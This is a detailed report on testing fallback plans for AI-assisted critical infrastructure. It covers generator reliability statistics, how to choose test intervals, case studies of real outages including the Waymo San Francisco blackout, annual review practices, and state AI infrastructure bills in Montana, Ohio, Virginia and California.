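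Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, examined smaller generators, of a size that a hospital or pumping station might own. One group of 239 was well maintained, with about 27 starts a year. The other, 147 generators in Hong Kong, was poorly maintained. The paper separates failures to start from failures while running, because a single yearly failure rate depends on how often the machine is used.

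| Generators | Fail to start | Fail while running | Fail at some point in a 24-hour power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | 0.22%, and another 0.33% fail to take the load or stop within the first hour | 0.12% per hour after the first | 3.2% |
| Smaller, well maintained | 0.13% | 0.06% per hour | 1.6% |
| Smaller, poorly maintained | 1.65% | 1.6% per hour | 34% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It leaves out the time when a generator is already out of service for testing or maintenance, which is another 1.5% at the nuclear plants. The 0.13% is approximate because only 35 of the 239 generators had records of the number of starts. Poor maintenance probably explains the Hong Kong results, but Marqusee and colleagues treat that group as only one example of poor maintenance.

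In a long power cut, failed starts matter far less than failures while the generator is running, which a short test is unlikely to catch. A generator like those in Hong Kong would pass a half-hour test more than 97% of the time but fail in about a third of day-long power cuts. A company that runs its generators for half an hour each month could get good results for years and still have a poor backup.

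The nuclear data offer a rare chance to check whether tests predict real performance. Between 2003 and 2022, the generators had to start 597 times because the equipment they supply had actually lost power. Ma expected 1.3 failures to start and found none. In 5,346 hours of real running after the first hour, there were four failures, compared with an expected 6.3. The tests were therefore a fair guide for these machines. But 597 real starts without a failure give an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, more than twice the expected rate of 0.22%. Without the tests, twenty years of emergencies across the industry could not have confirmed the expected rate.

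Several generators together are much more reliable than one. Ma (2025) calculated in *System Study* that the emergency power systems at 93 US reactors, which have at least two sources of power, would fail in an average of 0.18% of 24-hour emergencies. That probability has fallen over the past ten years. The calculation includes shared failures but not attempts by staff to restore power.

These rates apply to generators that start every few weeks and may not hold for one that starts once a year. If starting the engine causes the failures, the rate stays at 0.22% per start. If the failures develop while the engine is idle, as when fuel degrades or a battery loses charge, the rate after a year could be about 3.6%. The figures don't separate the two causes.

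### Software and people are not generators

The generator results apply reasonably well to pumps, valves and other machines that wear out, but poorly to software, which does not. A program that passes a test will pass it again under the same conditions, so repeating the test proves almost nothing. Its faults mostly come from changes to the program or to whatever it is connected to.

For software, the company should therefore count faults per change. Suppose the vendor updates the AI every month, and each update has a 2% chance of breaking the switch to fixed rules. That makes 0.24 faults a year, and a yearly test would leave the switch broken about 11% of the time. Checking the switch within a day of every update would cut this to under 0.1%. Checking it on a copy of the system before the update goes live would be better still.

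People also differ from generators because they begin to lose skill as soon as practice ends, so their chance of failure rises gradually rather than when a particular fault arises. A test also trains the people who take it, so a good result in October partly reflects what they learned in July. The company should therefore measure staff performance over time instead of classing each team as working or broken.

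### The cost of testing too often

Tests reveal faults, but the company should not run them constantly, because a test can also disturb the service, wear out equipment, leave something in the wrong position, or make the backup unavailable while it runs. Kim, Martorell and colleagues estimated some of these harms for US nuclear plants in the early 1990s, in *Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*.

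In one analysis, each test of the valves that isolate a reactor's main steam lines had a 6.7% chance of causing a disturbance that would lead to a reactor shutdown. As the time between tests grows, the risk from these disturbances falls and the risk from hidden valve faults rises. The two risks were equal, and their sum was lowest, at 54 days. At least one plant had been testing every two weeks, which by this estimate did more harm than good.

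When the researchers accounted for wear on diesel generators, they found that monthly tests did more good than harm for about five years after an overhaul, and quarterly tests for about 28 years, although by then the total risk with quarterly tests was about three times as high. They urged caution about these numbers, which came from studies of many different generators. They also advised against extending a test interval too far at once, for example by more than doubling it, because staff who seldom perform a test may make more mistakes.

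The best interval balances the two kinds of harm. If each test costs C, including the average damage it causes, and being without a backup would cost D a year on average, the total yearly cost is

C/T + rTD/2.

This is lowest when

T = √(2C/(rD)).

Golay's MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management*, use the same formula with hours of lost availability in place of money. In his example, a fault arises on average every 10,000 hours, a test takes 25 hours, and one test in 100 leads to a 60-hour repair. The best interval between tests is about 715 hours, or 30 days.

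The water company can apply the formula to its live test of the whole service. In the figures used earlier to justify that test, C is $25,000 and D is $500,000 a year, equivalent to a $2 million loss once every four years. If a hidden fault arises once every ten years, the best interval between tests is one year. The result comes out at exactly one year only because the figures are invented, but it shows the conditions under which a yearly test makes sense.

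Choosing a somewhat wrong test interval adds little cost. Testing yearly costs the company an annual average of $50,000, counting both the tests and the hidden faults, while testing every six months or every two years would cost about $62,500 a year. This is another reason to spend effort on coverage first.

The interval should still be shorter where a failure would do much more harm. If a test at an ordinary station costs $200 and D is $4,000 a year, the formula again gives an interval of one year. If a station supplies a hospital and D is 16 times as high, the interval falls to three months.

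### Choosing the intervals

The parts of the plan fail in different ways, so no single test interval suits them all. A reasonable schedule for the water company would be as follows.

| When | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Start each generator and run it under load for at least an hour. Call the crews on the backup radios. Compare the fixed pumping schedule with last month's demand | These parts decay while idle, and the tests are cheap |
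| Quarterly | Stations that supply hospitals, and staff practice without the AI | A failure would do more harm, or skills fade too quickly for a yearly test |
| Yearly | Every other site, a 24-hour run of each important generator, and the live tests of the whole service | These tests have wide coverage but cost more or carry more risk |
| After every model update | The switch to fixed rules, the limits on the AI's output and the alarms that show it is wrong | A change can break them immediately |
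| After every plant change | The fixed rules and manual procedures for the affected sites | A new pump or housing estate can make the old ones useless |

The monthly generator runs are in addition to the yearly programme, which tests each site's generator only once. Over time, the wear from these runs, which Kim and colleagues describe, will also mean the generators need overhauls.

The checks after updates are the easiest to leave out because they have no fixed date, but they are among the most valuable. If each one costs $200, twelve a year cost $2,400. Reducing the time with a broken switch from 11% to almost nothing saves an average of about $55,000 a year, using the same $500,000 loss as before. The company should make the check a condition of installing the update. Otherwise it could pass its test in October, install a faulty update in November, and report a successful annual test for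 the next 11 months without a working switch.

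## Where plans have failed in real outages

Real outages strain parts of a plan that a yearly test leaves out. Investigators or the companies involved have described some of these outages in detail, and this section uses six of them: the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015, the ransomware attack on the aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, the Texas freeze of 2021, the British air traffic failure of 2023, the Iberian blackout of 2025, and the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco later that year.

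The six cases can show how plans fail but not how often, because famous failures are a biased sample. Suppose companies lose a control system 1,000 times a year and the fallback works 990 times. Reporters and regulators will mostly write about the other ten, and someone who read only their accounts would conclude that fallbacks almost never work. Only the San Francisco case involves AI. The other five involve the loss of ordinary automation or electricity, and none of the six involves an AI giving wrong output that nobody noticed.

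### Working by hand in Ukraine and at Norsk Hydro

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. To hinder the companies' response, the attackers also wiped control-room computers, flooded a call centre with fake calls, and overwrote the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, so that staff could not close the breakers remotely.

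The attackers had destroyed the remote control, but the breakers still worked without it, so the companies sent crews to the substations to close them by hand. Power returned within about six hours. It is unclear whether the companies had ever rehearsed this. A 2016 analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and NERC's information-sharing centre describes the attack in detail.

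Normal operation took much longer to restore than power. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working, and staff had to do some of the switching on site. If the water company lost remote control of 30 stations in the same way, and their local controllers could not run unattended, it would need about 21 of its 40 technicians until the repairs were finished, based on the staffing figures used earlier. It could therefore run short of staff in the third week even if it restored supply on the first day.

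Norsk Hydro makes aluminium and runs hydroelectric plants. On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through its computers in many countries, encrypting files so that the attackers could demand payment. The company cut its plants off from one another, switched to manual work where it could, refused to pay, and rebuilt its systems from backups.

Manual work replaced the computers better for some products than for others. The company reported that its hydroelectric plants ran normally and its smelters kept producing with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into shapes for particular customers was at about half its normal output after two days. A week after the attack it had reached 70 to 80%, except for a unit making parts for buildings, which had almost stopped. The company estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million.

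The difference probably comes from how much information each job needs. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, but press operators work to order and need to know who ordered what. The water company's pumping is like the smelter's work, because filling a reservoir doesn't require the customer database. Delivering bottled water to people who depend on it for medical treatment is more like the press work, and would stop without a printed list of addresses.

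### Two air traffic computers and one flight plan

NATS, Britain's air traffic company, had a backup computer ready to take over if its flight-planning system failed. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, both failed within seconds of each other.

The system takes the flight plans that airlines file, finds the part of each route in British airspace, and passes it to air traffic controllers. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, to which a European system had already added extra waypoints (named points along the route). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next.

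The software first found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected two waypoints because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The software accepted it because the original plan contained DVL, but in that plan the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

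The backup took over, received the same flight plan, and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. In the beta-factor model, β was 1 for this kind of fault, because both systems ran the same software on the same data. A third identical copy would have delayed the outage by only a few seconds.

The machines had reached a safe state in which they did not deliver the service. If the software had set aside the one suspicious plan and processed the rest, an employee could have handled that plan by hand, as staff already did with the few plans the system rejected on an ordinary day.

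The system had shown no sign that it would fail. Its supplier finished testing it in August 2018, and it then processed more than 15 million flight plans, according to The Stack. Even with no failures in 15 million plans, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about one in five million. The system handled about three million plans a year, so this record could not rule out an average of one failure every 20 months.

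NATS's remaining fallback was to type in flight plans by hand. The automated system handled 700 to 800 plans an hour at busy times, and staff could enter about 60. The control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this, so each handled a plan roughly every seven minutes. To keep up with 800 an hour at that speed, NATS would have needed about 93 terminals and people trained to use them. Its other centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but staff there had learned only how to make minor edits.

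NATS had described manual entry as a contingency that allowed safe service to continue. The service did remain safe, because NATS and the European authorities held back most of the traffic, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reported safety incident that resulted directly from the failure. NATS could have calculated years earlier that staff would be able to enter only about 360 plans in six hours, when normal traffic, at 750 plans an hour, would produce 4,500.

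The repair also took longer because the engineer needed for it was not on site. A junior engineer at Swanwick began checks immediately, but nobody contacted the more senior engineer for 34 minutes, and then the system could not readily verify that engineer's login details, according to Newswav. The senior engineer was on duty at home and took 90 minutes to reach the site, The Independent reported. Together the two delays come to more than two hours, longer than the 90 minutes the water company has to correct a wrong chlorine dose.

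The automated system was running again just before 14:30, about six hours after it failed, but flight restrictions lasted until 18:00, according to Tech Monitor. Airlines cancelled about 1,600 flights. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. The panel made 34 recommendations, including that suppliers should join the response much sooner, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*.

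NATS quickly added a filter to block the same combination of waypoints. That was sensible, but the filter deals only with a trigger that had occurred once in five years. Training the staff at Prestwick, or keeping a senior engineer on site on the busiest days, would also help with triggers nobody has thought of.

### Texas in the cold

Two backups can also fail together even if they share no software. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas stopped so many power plants that the grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut power to millions of people to save the grid. Early on 15 February, the grid's frequency, which should stay close to 60 cycles a second, remained below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have gone dark.

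For that event, ERCOT's plan relied on 28 black-start units, which are generators that can start without electricity from the grid. An inquiry by FERC, NERC and regional regulators found that 82% of them had a breakdown, a loss of output or a failed start during the storm. If each unit had independently had a 10% chance of such a problem, about three would have been affected instead of 23. But the units were exposed to the same cold as the plants they were meant to restart, and many depended on the same gas supply.

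ERCOT requires such units to pass regular tests. A start on a mild day checks the engine and its controls, but not whether gas will still reach the plant after three days of frost. Starting each unit more often in April would not have solved this problem, because the extra tests would not have covered fuel supply in freezing weather.

ERCOT never had to restart the grid, so nobody knows how badly the attempt would have gone. The 23 units may not all have had trouble at the same time, and a restart needs only some of them. ERCOT saved the grid by ordering power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts. But more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its aftermath.

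The water company's generators have a similar weakness. Diesel can thicken in the cold, and a battery that usually starts an engine easily may fail in winter. The company should run at least some of its monthly generator tests on the coldest mornings, even though it does its live tests of the whole service in good weather.

### Restarting Spain and Portugal

Spain and Portugal had to restart a dead grid after their power systems collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published the final report in March 2026.

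The automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency and is usually remedied by disconnecting some customers. This time the voltage rose too high, so generators disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage higher still.

Manual control was too slow. Spain's control-room staff had to connect shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, by hand. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Some were off only because staff had disconnected them minutes earlier, when the voltage was too low. The panel recommended automatic switching.

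The restoration went much better. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and started some of its own plants, while Portugal began with two black-start plants and later drew on its connection to Spain, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22. Spain had power at all its transmission substations by 04:00 and had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, said the last event of this size had taken almost three days to resolve, quoted in ECO News' *The Iberian blackout was the worst in Europe*.

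Restoration could have been faster. Several plants required to start without outside power could not do so stably and joined the grid only after power reached them from elsewhere, according to the Spanish government's report, published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office. Attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, so neighbouring areas had to supply them.

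European rules already required black-start plants to prove at least every three years that they could start without outside power, but the panel asked for realistic mandatory tests at the same interval. A realistic test checks that a plant can start and then keep a small, isolated area stable while customers reconnect in large blocks and solar panels that nobody can control come back on. The panel wants the tests to include different operating modes and particular loads, such as the pumps at hydroelectric plants. Digital Substation adds that plants should repeat the tests after any significant change to their voltage control or protection. The public version of the government's report blanks out the details of individual plants, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether the plants that failed had recently passed a test.

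Several distribution companies also could not operate some substations remotely, even after power returned. They had to send crews, as the Ukrainian companies did, and the crews had trouble reaching their control rooms by telephone. The transmission companies' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distributors and generators failed. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

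The water company should expect the same after a long power cut. If 30 stations regained power but did not reconnect to SCADA, and each visit took half an hour, the visits would take 15 hours in total. Nine technicians could do them in an hour and 40 minutes if control room staff could tell them which stations to visit.

The eight American companies in the 2017 FERC study thought a full restoration might take more than a day. Spain needed less than a day, but its neighbours' grids were still running. Texas has only weak links to other grids, so a full restoration there in 2021 would have depended much more on its own black-start units.

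### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless taxis needed their fallback even though their AI was still working. The power cut began at about 13:09 on 20 December 2025 and hit some 130,000 electricity customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, had hundreds of taxis.

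Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo added these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up.

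Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that some Waymo cars stalled in intersections, blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles. Stopping is usually safe for one car, but it is much less safe for a city when many cars stop at the same time.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 1,200 an hour. If 1,000 requests arrive each hour, most cars wait only briefly. If 1,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and a car that asks for help after one hour waits 15 minutes. techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* could not find out how many remote staff Waymo had available, but noted that its remote assistance had passed an outside audit, which Waymo announced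 the month before. Passing the audit evidently did not mean that the staff could cope with a blackout across a third of the city.

Some of the stalled robotaxis also blocked others, according to Stanford CIS. It suggested that remote staff may have difficulty clearing such a jam if they treat each car separately, because certain cars have to move before others can.

The power cut may have weakened the fallback while increasing the need for it. It also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote staff rely on live pictures from the cars. It is uncertain how much this contributed, since Waymo blames the number of requests in its account and does not mention a loss of connection.

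Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had trouble. Waymo suspended it later, as the outage continued and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. It told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in groups.

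Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This should shorten the queue of cars waiting for help in the next blackout, but it relies more on the AI. It would help less in an earthquake, when the cars might have other reasons to ask for help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. A rule that takes cars off the road whenever the average wait for help exceeds, say, a minute would work whatever the cause, as long as the cars could still receive the order or follow the rule on their own.

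The water company could create the same problem for itself if its AI asks the supervisor to approve any unusual pumping target. It might ask five times on a normal day, but in a storm it might ask about all 120 sites within a few minutes. At three minutes each, the supervisor would need six hours to answer, which is all the time the reservoir in the first example had to spare. Each request therefore needs a time limit, after which the site returns to its fixed rules.

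### Faults that recur

Some of the same weaknesses appear in cases that otherwise have little in common.

| Fault | Clearest cases | A test that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The backup fails for the same reason as the main system | UK air traffic, Texas | Give the backup the data that stopped the main system; start generators in severe cold |
| Too few trained people | UK air traffic, San Francisco | Time one person doing the task, then multiply by the number of tasks on the worst day |
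| The expert is out of reach | UK air traffic | Call the expert without notice on a public holiday and have them log in from home |
| The backup's capacity is far below demand | UK air traffic, San Francisco, Norsk Hydro's made-to-order products | Run the backup for an hour at peak demand |
| Communications fail | Ukraine, Spain and Portugal | Switch off the normal telephones and use the backup ones for 24 hours |
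| Normal operation returns slowly | Ukraine, Norsk Hydro, UK air traffic | Continue the test until the main system is back and the backlog is gone |

The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. The problem of the absent expert is documented in only one case, although the same delay could easily occur anywhere that relies on people on call. The shared causes in Britain and Texas are well documented, but testers would have struggled to find them in advance. They were unlikely, for example, to think of testing a flight plan that contained two places called DVL.

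A company can ask what it would do if its main system and first backup both stopped, without having to predict why. In Britain, the next fallback was seven terminals. Asking the question costs almost nothing, and the water company can do it in its February tabletop exercise by announcing that the AI and the fixed schedule in SCADA have both stopped working.

Shortages of staff and capacity are the easiest faults to find, because finding them takes only arithmetic, but they are also easy to overlook, because a weak backup can handle small failures. Seven terminals were enough for the handful of flight plans that the British system rejected each day, and Waymo's remote staff had coped with smaller power cuts. Both companies had evidence that their fallback worked, but not at the scale they eventually needed.

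Recovery is slow for a different reason in each case. The Ukrainian companies had to replace damaged devices. British air traffic control had its computer back by 14:30 but still needed three and a half hours to lift the restrictions. Similarly, the water company needs a day and a half after a crash to raise its reservoirs from 40% to 70%. A plan to restore the AI within four hours therefore does not guarantee normal service within that time.

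### What worked

Something also worked in each case, and it usually did not depend on what had failed. Ukrainian crews could close a breaker without the control-room computers. Spain drew on grids in France and Morocco that were still running. In Britain, military flights continued almost normally during the air traffic failure because military controllers did not get their flight information through the broken system.

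Companies also succeeded when they could quickly reduce demand to match the remaining capacity. British air traffic control delayed departures, and ERCOT cut off customers before the whole grid could collapse. Waymo, by its own account, completed most of the trips under way before its cars pulled over or returned to their depots. But the British restrictions applied only to flights from Europe and neighbouring regions and could not hold back aircraft already in the air, so controllers had to keep some capacity free for them. The water company's rationing table has the same purpose, and its public appeal is similarly hard to enforce.

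Older equipment that people can work by hand clearly helped in Ukraine and probably in Norsk Hydro's smelters. But older equipment isn't always better. Spain's manually switched reactors were too slow to prevent the blackout, and heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reported that the experts want automation to replace such manual work. Manual control is valuable as a backup for automatic control if the process is slow enough for people to manage, as pumping usually is.

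The cases give weaker evidence that recent practice and spare staff help, though both are plausible reasons for success. Nobody measured how often the Ukrainian crews had switched breakers by hand, or how many more people Norsk Hydro needed. The best evidence is the failure at Prestwick, which had the terminals but no one trained to enter a full flight plan.

The water company can keep a manual option most cheaply by including it when it buys new equipment. Suppose a handwheel adds $500 to the price of a motorised valve, and each of the 120 sites has four such valves. The total is $240,000, or about $12,000 a year over the 20 years or so in which the company replaces the valves anyway. Fitting the handwheels later would cost more. If a station's only control is a touchscreen and an attack has disabled it, a technician sent there can't operate the station.

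## Annual review, legal duties and outside checks

The water company could pass every test and still end up with an out-of-date plan, because each test measures how the backup performed on one day. In a yearly review, managers compare the plan's assumptions with what has happened since the last review: test results, real incidents, updates to the AI, changes to the plant, and staff who have joined or left. They need records and the authority to spend money, but no equipment. November suits the water company because the October test is over and the January document check can start from a corrected plan.

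### Comparing the plan with the year's records

The first review might find the following.

| What the plan assumes | What the records show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Demand peaks at 80,000 cubic metres a day | It reached 83,500, and fixed rules can deliver only 82,000 | Without the AI, the company would need its industrial contracts on the hottest days |
| About 34 technicians are at work in any week | Three have left, so the figure is about 31 | Running 50 stations by hand would take each of them 48 paid hours a week instead of 44 |
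| Staff check the switch to fixed rules after every AI update | The vendor issued 17 updates, and staff checked 12 | Any of the other five could have broken the switch without anyone noticing |
| The planning engineer reacts to bad forecasts by the next working day | Before a holiday weekend, the next working day was four days away | The weekend supervisor gets the same authority |
| A fixed dose uses 150 kilograms of chlorine a day | Dirtier river water has raised the winter dose from 2 to 2.2 milligrams per litre | The stock lasts 27 days instead of 30 |

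All of this came out without a failed test. The company could have passed its July test at the new peak, because the reservoirs would have made up the difference for a few hours. But if peak demand grows by 2% a year, it will exceed 88,000 cubic metres in the third year, and fixed rules and industrial contracts together will no longer cover it. A new treatment works may take longer than that to plan and build.

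Managers should also look for expected events that are missing from the records. The chlorine alarm that waits for three readings should produce about ten false alarms a year. If the log shows none, somebody may have turned the alarm off.

### Owners, deadlines and retests

Each fault should be owned by a named person with the budget to fix it. It also needs a deadline, a way to manage until it is fixed, and a retest.

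| Fault | Owner and deadline | Until then | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stations returned to a schedule from 2023 | Control engineer, 30 days | A technician stays on call for both stations | Run both on fixed rules for a day |
| The backup radios failed in one valley | Communications manager, 60 days | Crews there carry satellite phones | Call from every site in the valley |
| Crews needed 81 hours of field work instead of 54 | Head of field staff, six months | The plan counts on 33 stations run by hand instead of 50 | Repeat the six-hour stage |

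The retest should repeat the failed step under similar conditions, and someone other than the owner should decide whether it passed. If a radio failed in a valley, for example, its replacement should be tested in that valley, because an invoice proves only that the new radio was bought.

Repair deadlines matter as much as the tests. If the company finds a fault in October and repairs it the following June, it knowingly goes without that part of its backup for another eight months. Only a director should be able to extend a deadline, and only in writing. If a fault affects something as important as the chlorine switch, the company should stop letting the AI set the dose until the retest.

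Managers may try to close a fault by changing the plan. If the switch took 70 minutes against a limit of 60, the easiest remedy is to raise the limit to 75. This is sometimes right, because the original limit was a guess. The review should then record the old limit, the new one and the calculation that justifies the change.

### Evidence for outsiders

A regulator, an insurer or a hospital that depends on the water company needs more than a certificate to judge the backup. They need to know when the company last ran without its AI, for how long, at what level of demand, and which connections it cut. They should see the measured times beside the pass marks the company set before the test. They also need a list of failures, retests, overdue repairs and any changes made since the test. Records that equipment made automatically during the test, such as SCADA's log of when each station stopped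 accepting the AI's targets, are harder to alter afterwards than a written report.

Some of this information would help an attacker, so the company can keep network diagrams and alarm settings on its premises for the regulator to inspect. It can publish a single page with the date and length of the last live test, the service delivered during the test, and the number of faults overdue for repair.

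An outsider can also pick a few sites at random and watch technicians switch them to fixed rules, much as federal staff can order a dam owner to open a gate. If 12 of the 120 sites had a broken backup, checking five would have about a 42% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 would have about a 90% chance.

It is less clear who should do this checking, since few people know both AI and pumping stations. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of independent organisations that would assess AI against safety standards (*2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the study and required it to consider licensing such organisations if it recommended them.

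### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called plans that mainly reassure people "fantasy documents". His cases included plans for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protecting Americans in a nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans would work, so planners likened the events to more familiar ones, for instance by treating a nuclear war as a very large natural disaster. The plans still helped the organisations by persuading regulators and the public that somebody had the danger under control. The planners were not necessarily lying, and some probably believed their plans.

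Several plans described earlier are somewhat like this. Britain's air traffic company listed manual entry as a contingency, although its staff could enter less than a tenth of the normal number of flight plans. Waymo's remote assistance passed an outside audit a month before a power cut overwhelmed it. It is hard to know how common such plans are, because a weak plan looks much like a good one until somebody uses it.

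Audits can encourage plans based on guesses. An auditor with two days and no engineering training can check that a plan exists, has a signature and is less than a year old, so a company that wants to pass will produce a plan that meets those requirements and no more. A water company can guard against this by checking who measured each figure in its plan, and when. Suppose the plan contains 25 figures, of which staff measured 14 in the past year and five before that, and the other six are guesses. The next year's tests should start with those six.

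Untested plans can still be useful, even if Clarke is right. Writing one can introduce control room staff to the hospital's engineers, which may help in an emergency nobody planned for. The danger comes when a company relies on a number in the plan as if somebody had measured it.

### Montana's dropped duties

A bill introduced in Montana in January 2025 would have made much of this a legal duty, in a section on critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Most of the bill restricts government by creating a "right to compute", under which state and local limits on the lawful use of computers must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

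The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required the "deployer", the organisation using the AI, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also had to "implement, annually review, and test" a policy containing a fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan, so that it could keep operating without the AI. Even this wording was loose, because "annually" clearly applies to the review but perhaps not to the test, and a company could have argued that a tabletop exercise was enough to test a policy.

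A Senate committee held a hearing on 30 January and passed an amended bill on 25 February, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 212*. The amendment removed the duties to have a shutdown capability and a tested plan. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on 16 April.

The law now in force, section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a deployer to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the AI. The policy must consider the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, or another recognised framework. The section sets no deadline and requires no review, test or fallback, and the act contains no penalty for ignoring it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the section does not require such a plan to mention AI.

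The law might not cover the water company's AI. It applies only to "critical" AI, which makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) doesn't define "consequential decision", but it excludes AI intended for narrow procedural tasks or for work preparatory to an assessment. A demand forecast would probably fall outside the law. Setting a chlorine dose seems consequential enough, but a lawyer could call it a narrow procedural task. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, called the requirement "pretty narrow".

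The amendment may also make a stricter rule harder to introduce later. The original bill listed returning AI-controlled infrastructure to human control as an example of a compelling government interest. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) replaces that example with one that only covers having the facility develop a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still defend a shutdown rule in court, but it could no longer cite an example in the law as support.

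Some accounts of Montana's law are out of date. In an article about the 2026 legislative sessions, the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, still described a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review as legal requirements in Montana. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) lists the act under a title that includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". A company that relied on either source would overestimate its legal duties, which is harmless. A more serious mistake is possible if a hospital relied on one, because it could wrongly assume that its water supplier had a tested way to switch off its AI.

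### Bills in Ohio, Virginia and California

Ohio's bill follows Montana's so closely that it repeats an apparent misprint, a reference to an international standard numbered 4200 (the AI management standard is ISO/IEC 42001). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 392* is a little stricter, because the company must adopt its policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and the policy must conform to a recognised framework rather than just take one into account. The bill does not require a yearly review, a test or a fallback. A House committee approved an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page does not show a vote by the full House.

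The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1521* (2026) includes a review at least once a year and after any material change to the AI. A company officer would also have to certify each year that the company has and follows a policy, and the state would keep a public register of these certifications. In return, a company that followed its policy would be protected from some claims for damages, though not for injury or death. The state could seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for a missing or materially false certification.

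This would give outsiders something to examine, but it rewards having a policy more than having a working backup. Because the protection depends on following the policy, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise very little in it. The bill also covers only AI that controls a facility "without contemporaneous human oversight", so the water company might avoid it by arguing that the supervisor who watches the screens provides that oversight. On 2 February 2026, a House committee postponed the bill to the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1521* (2026).

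California's SB 833 instead required a person to watch the AI in real time and approve each action before the AI carried it out. It applied only to state agencies that run or oversee critical infrastructure. Suppose such an agency had 120 sites and its AI changed one target at each site every hour. Staff would have to approve 2,880 actions a day. At one minute each, this would occupy two people around the clock, which would take about ten employees to cover. The bill let an agency review the AI's actions periodically instead if prior approval would be substantially disruptive, so the busiest systems would probably have had the least human control.

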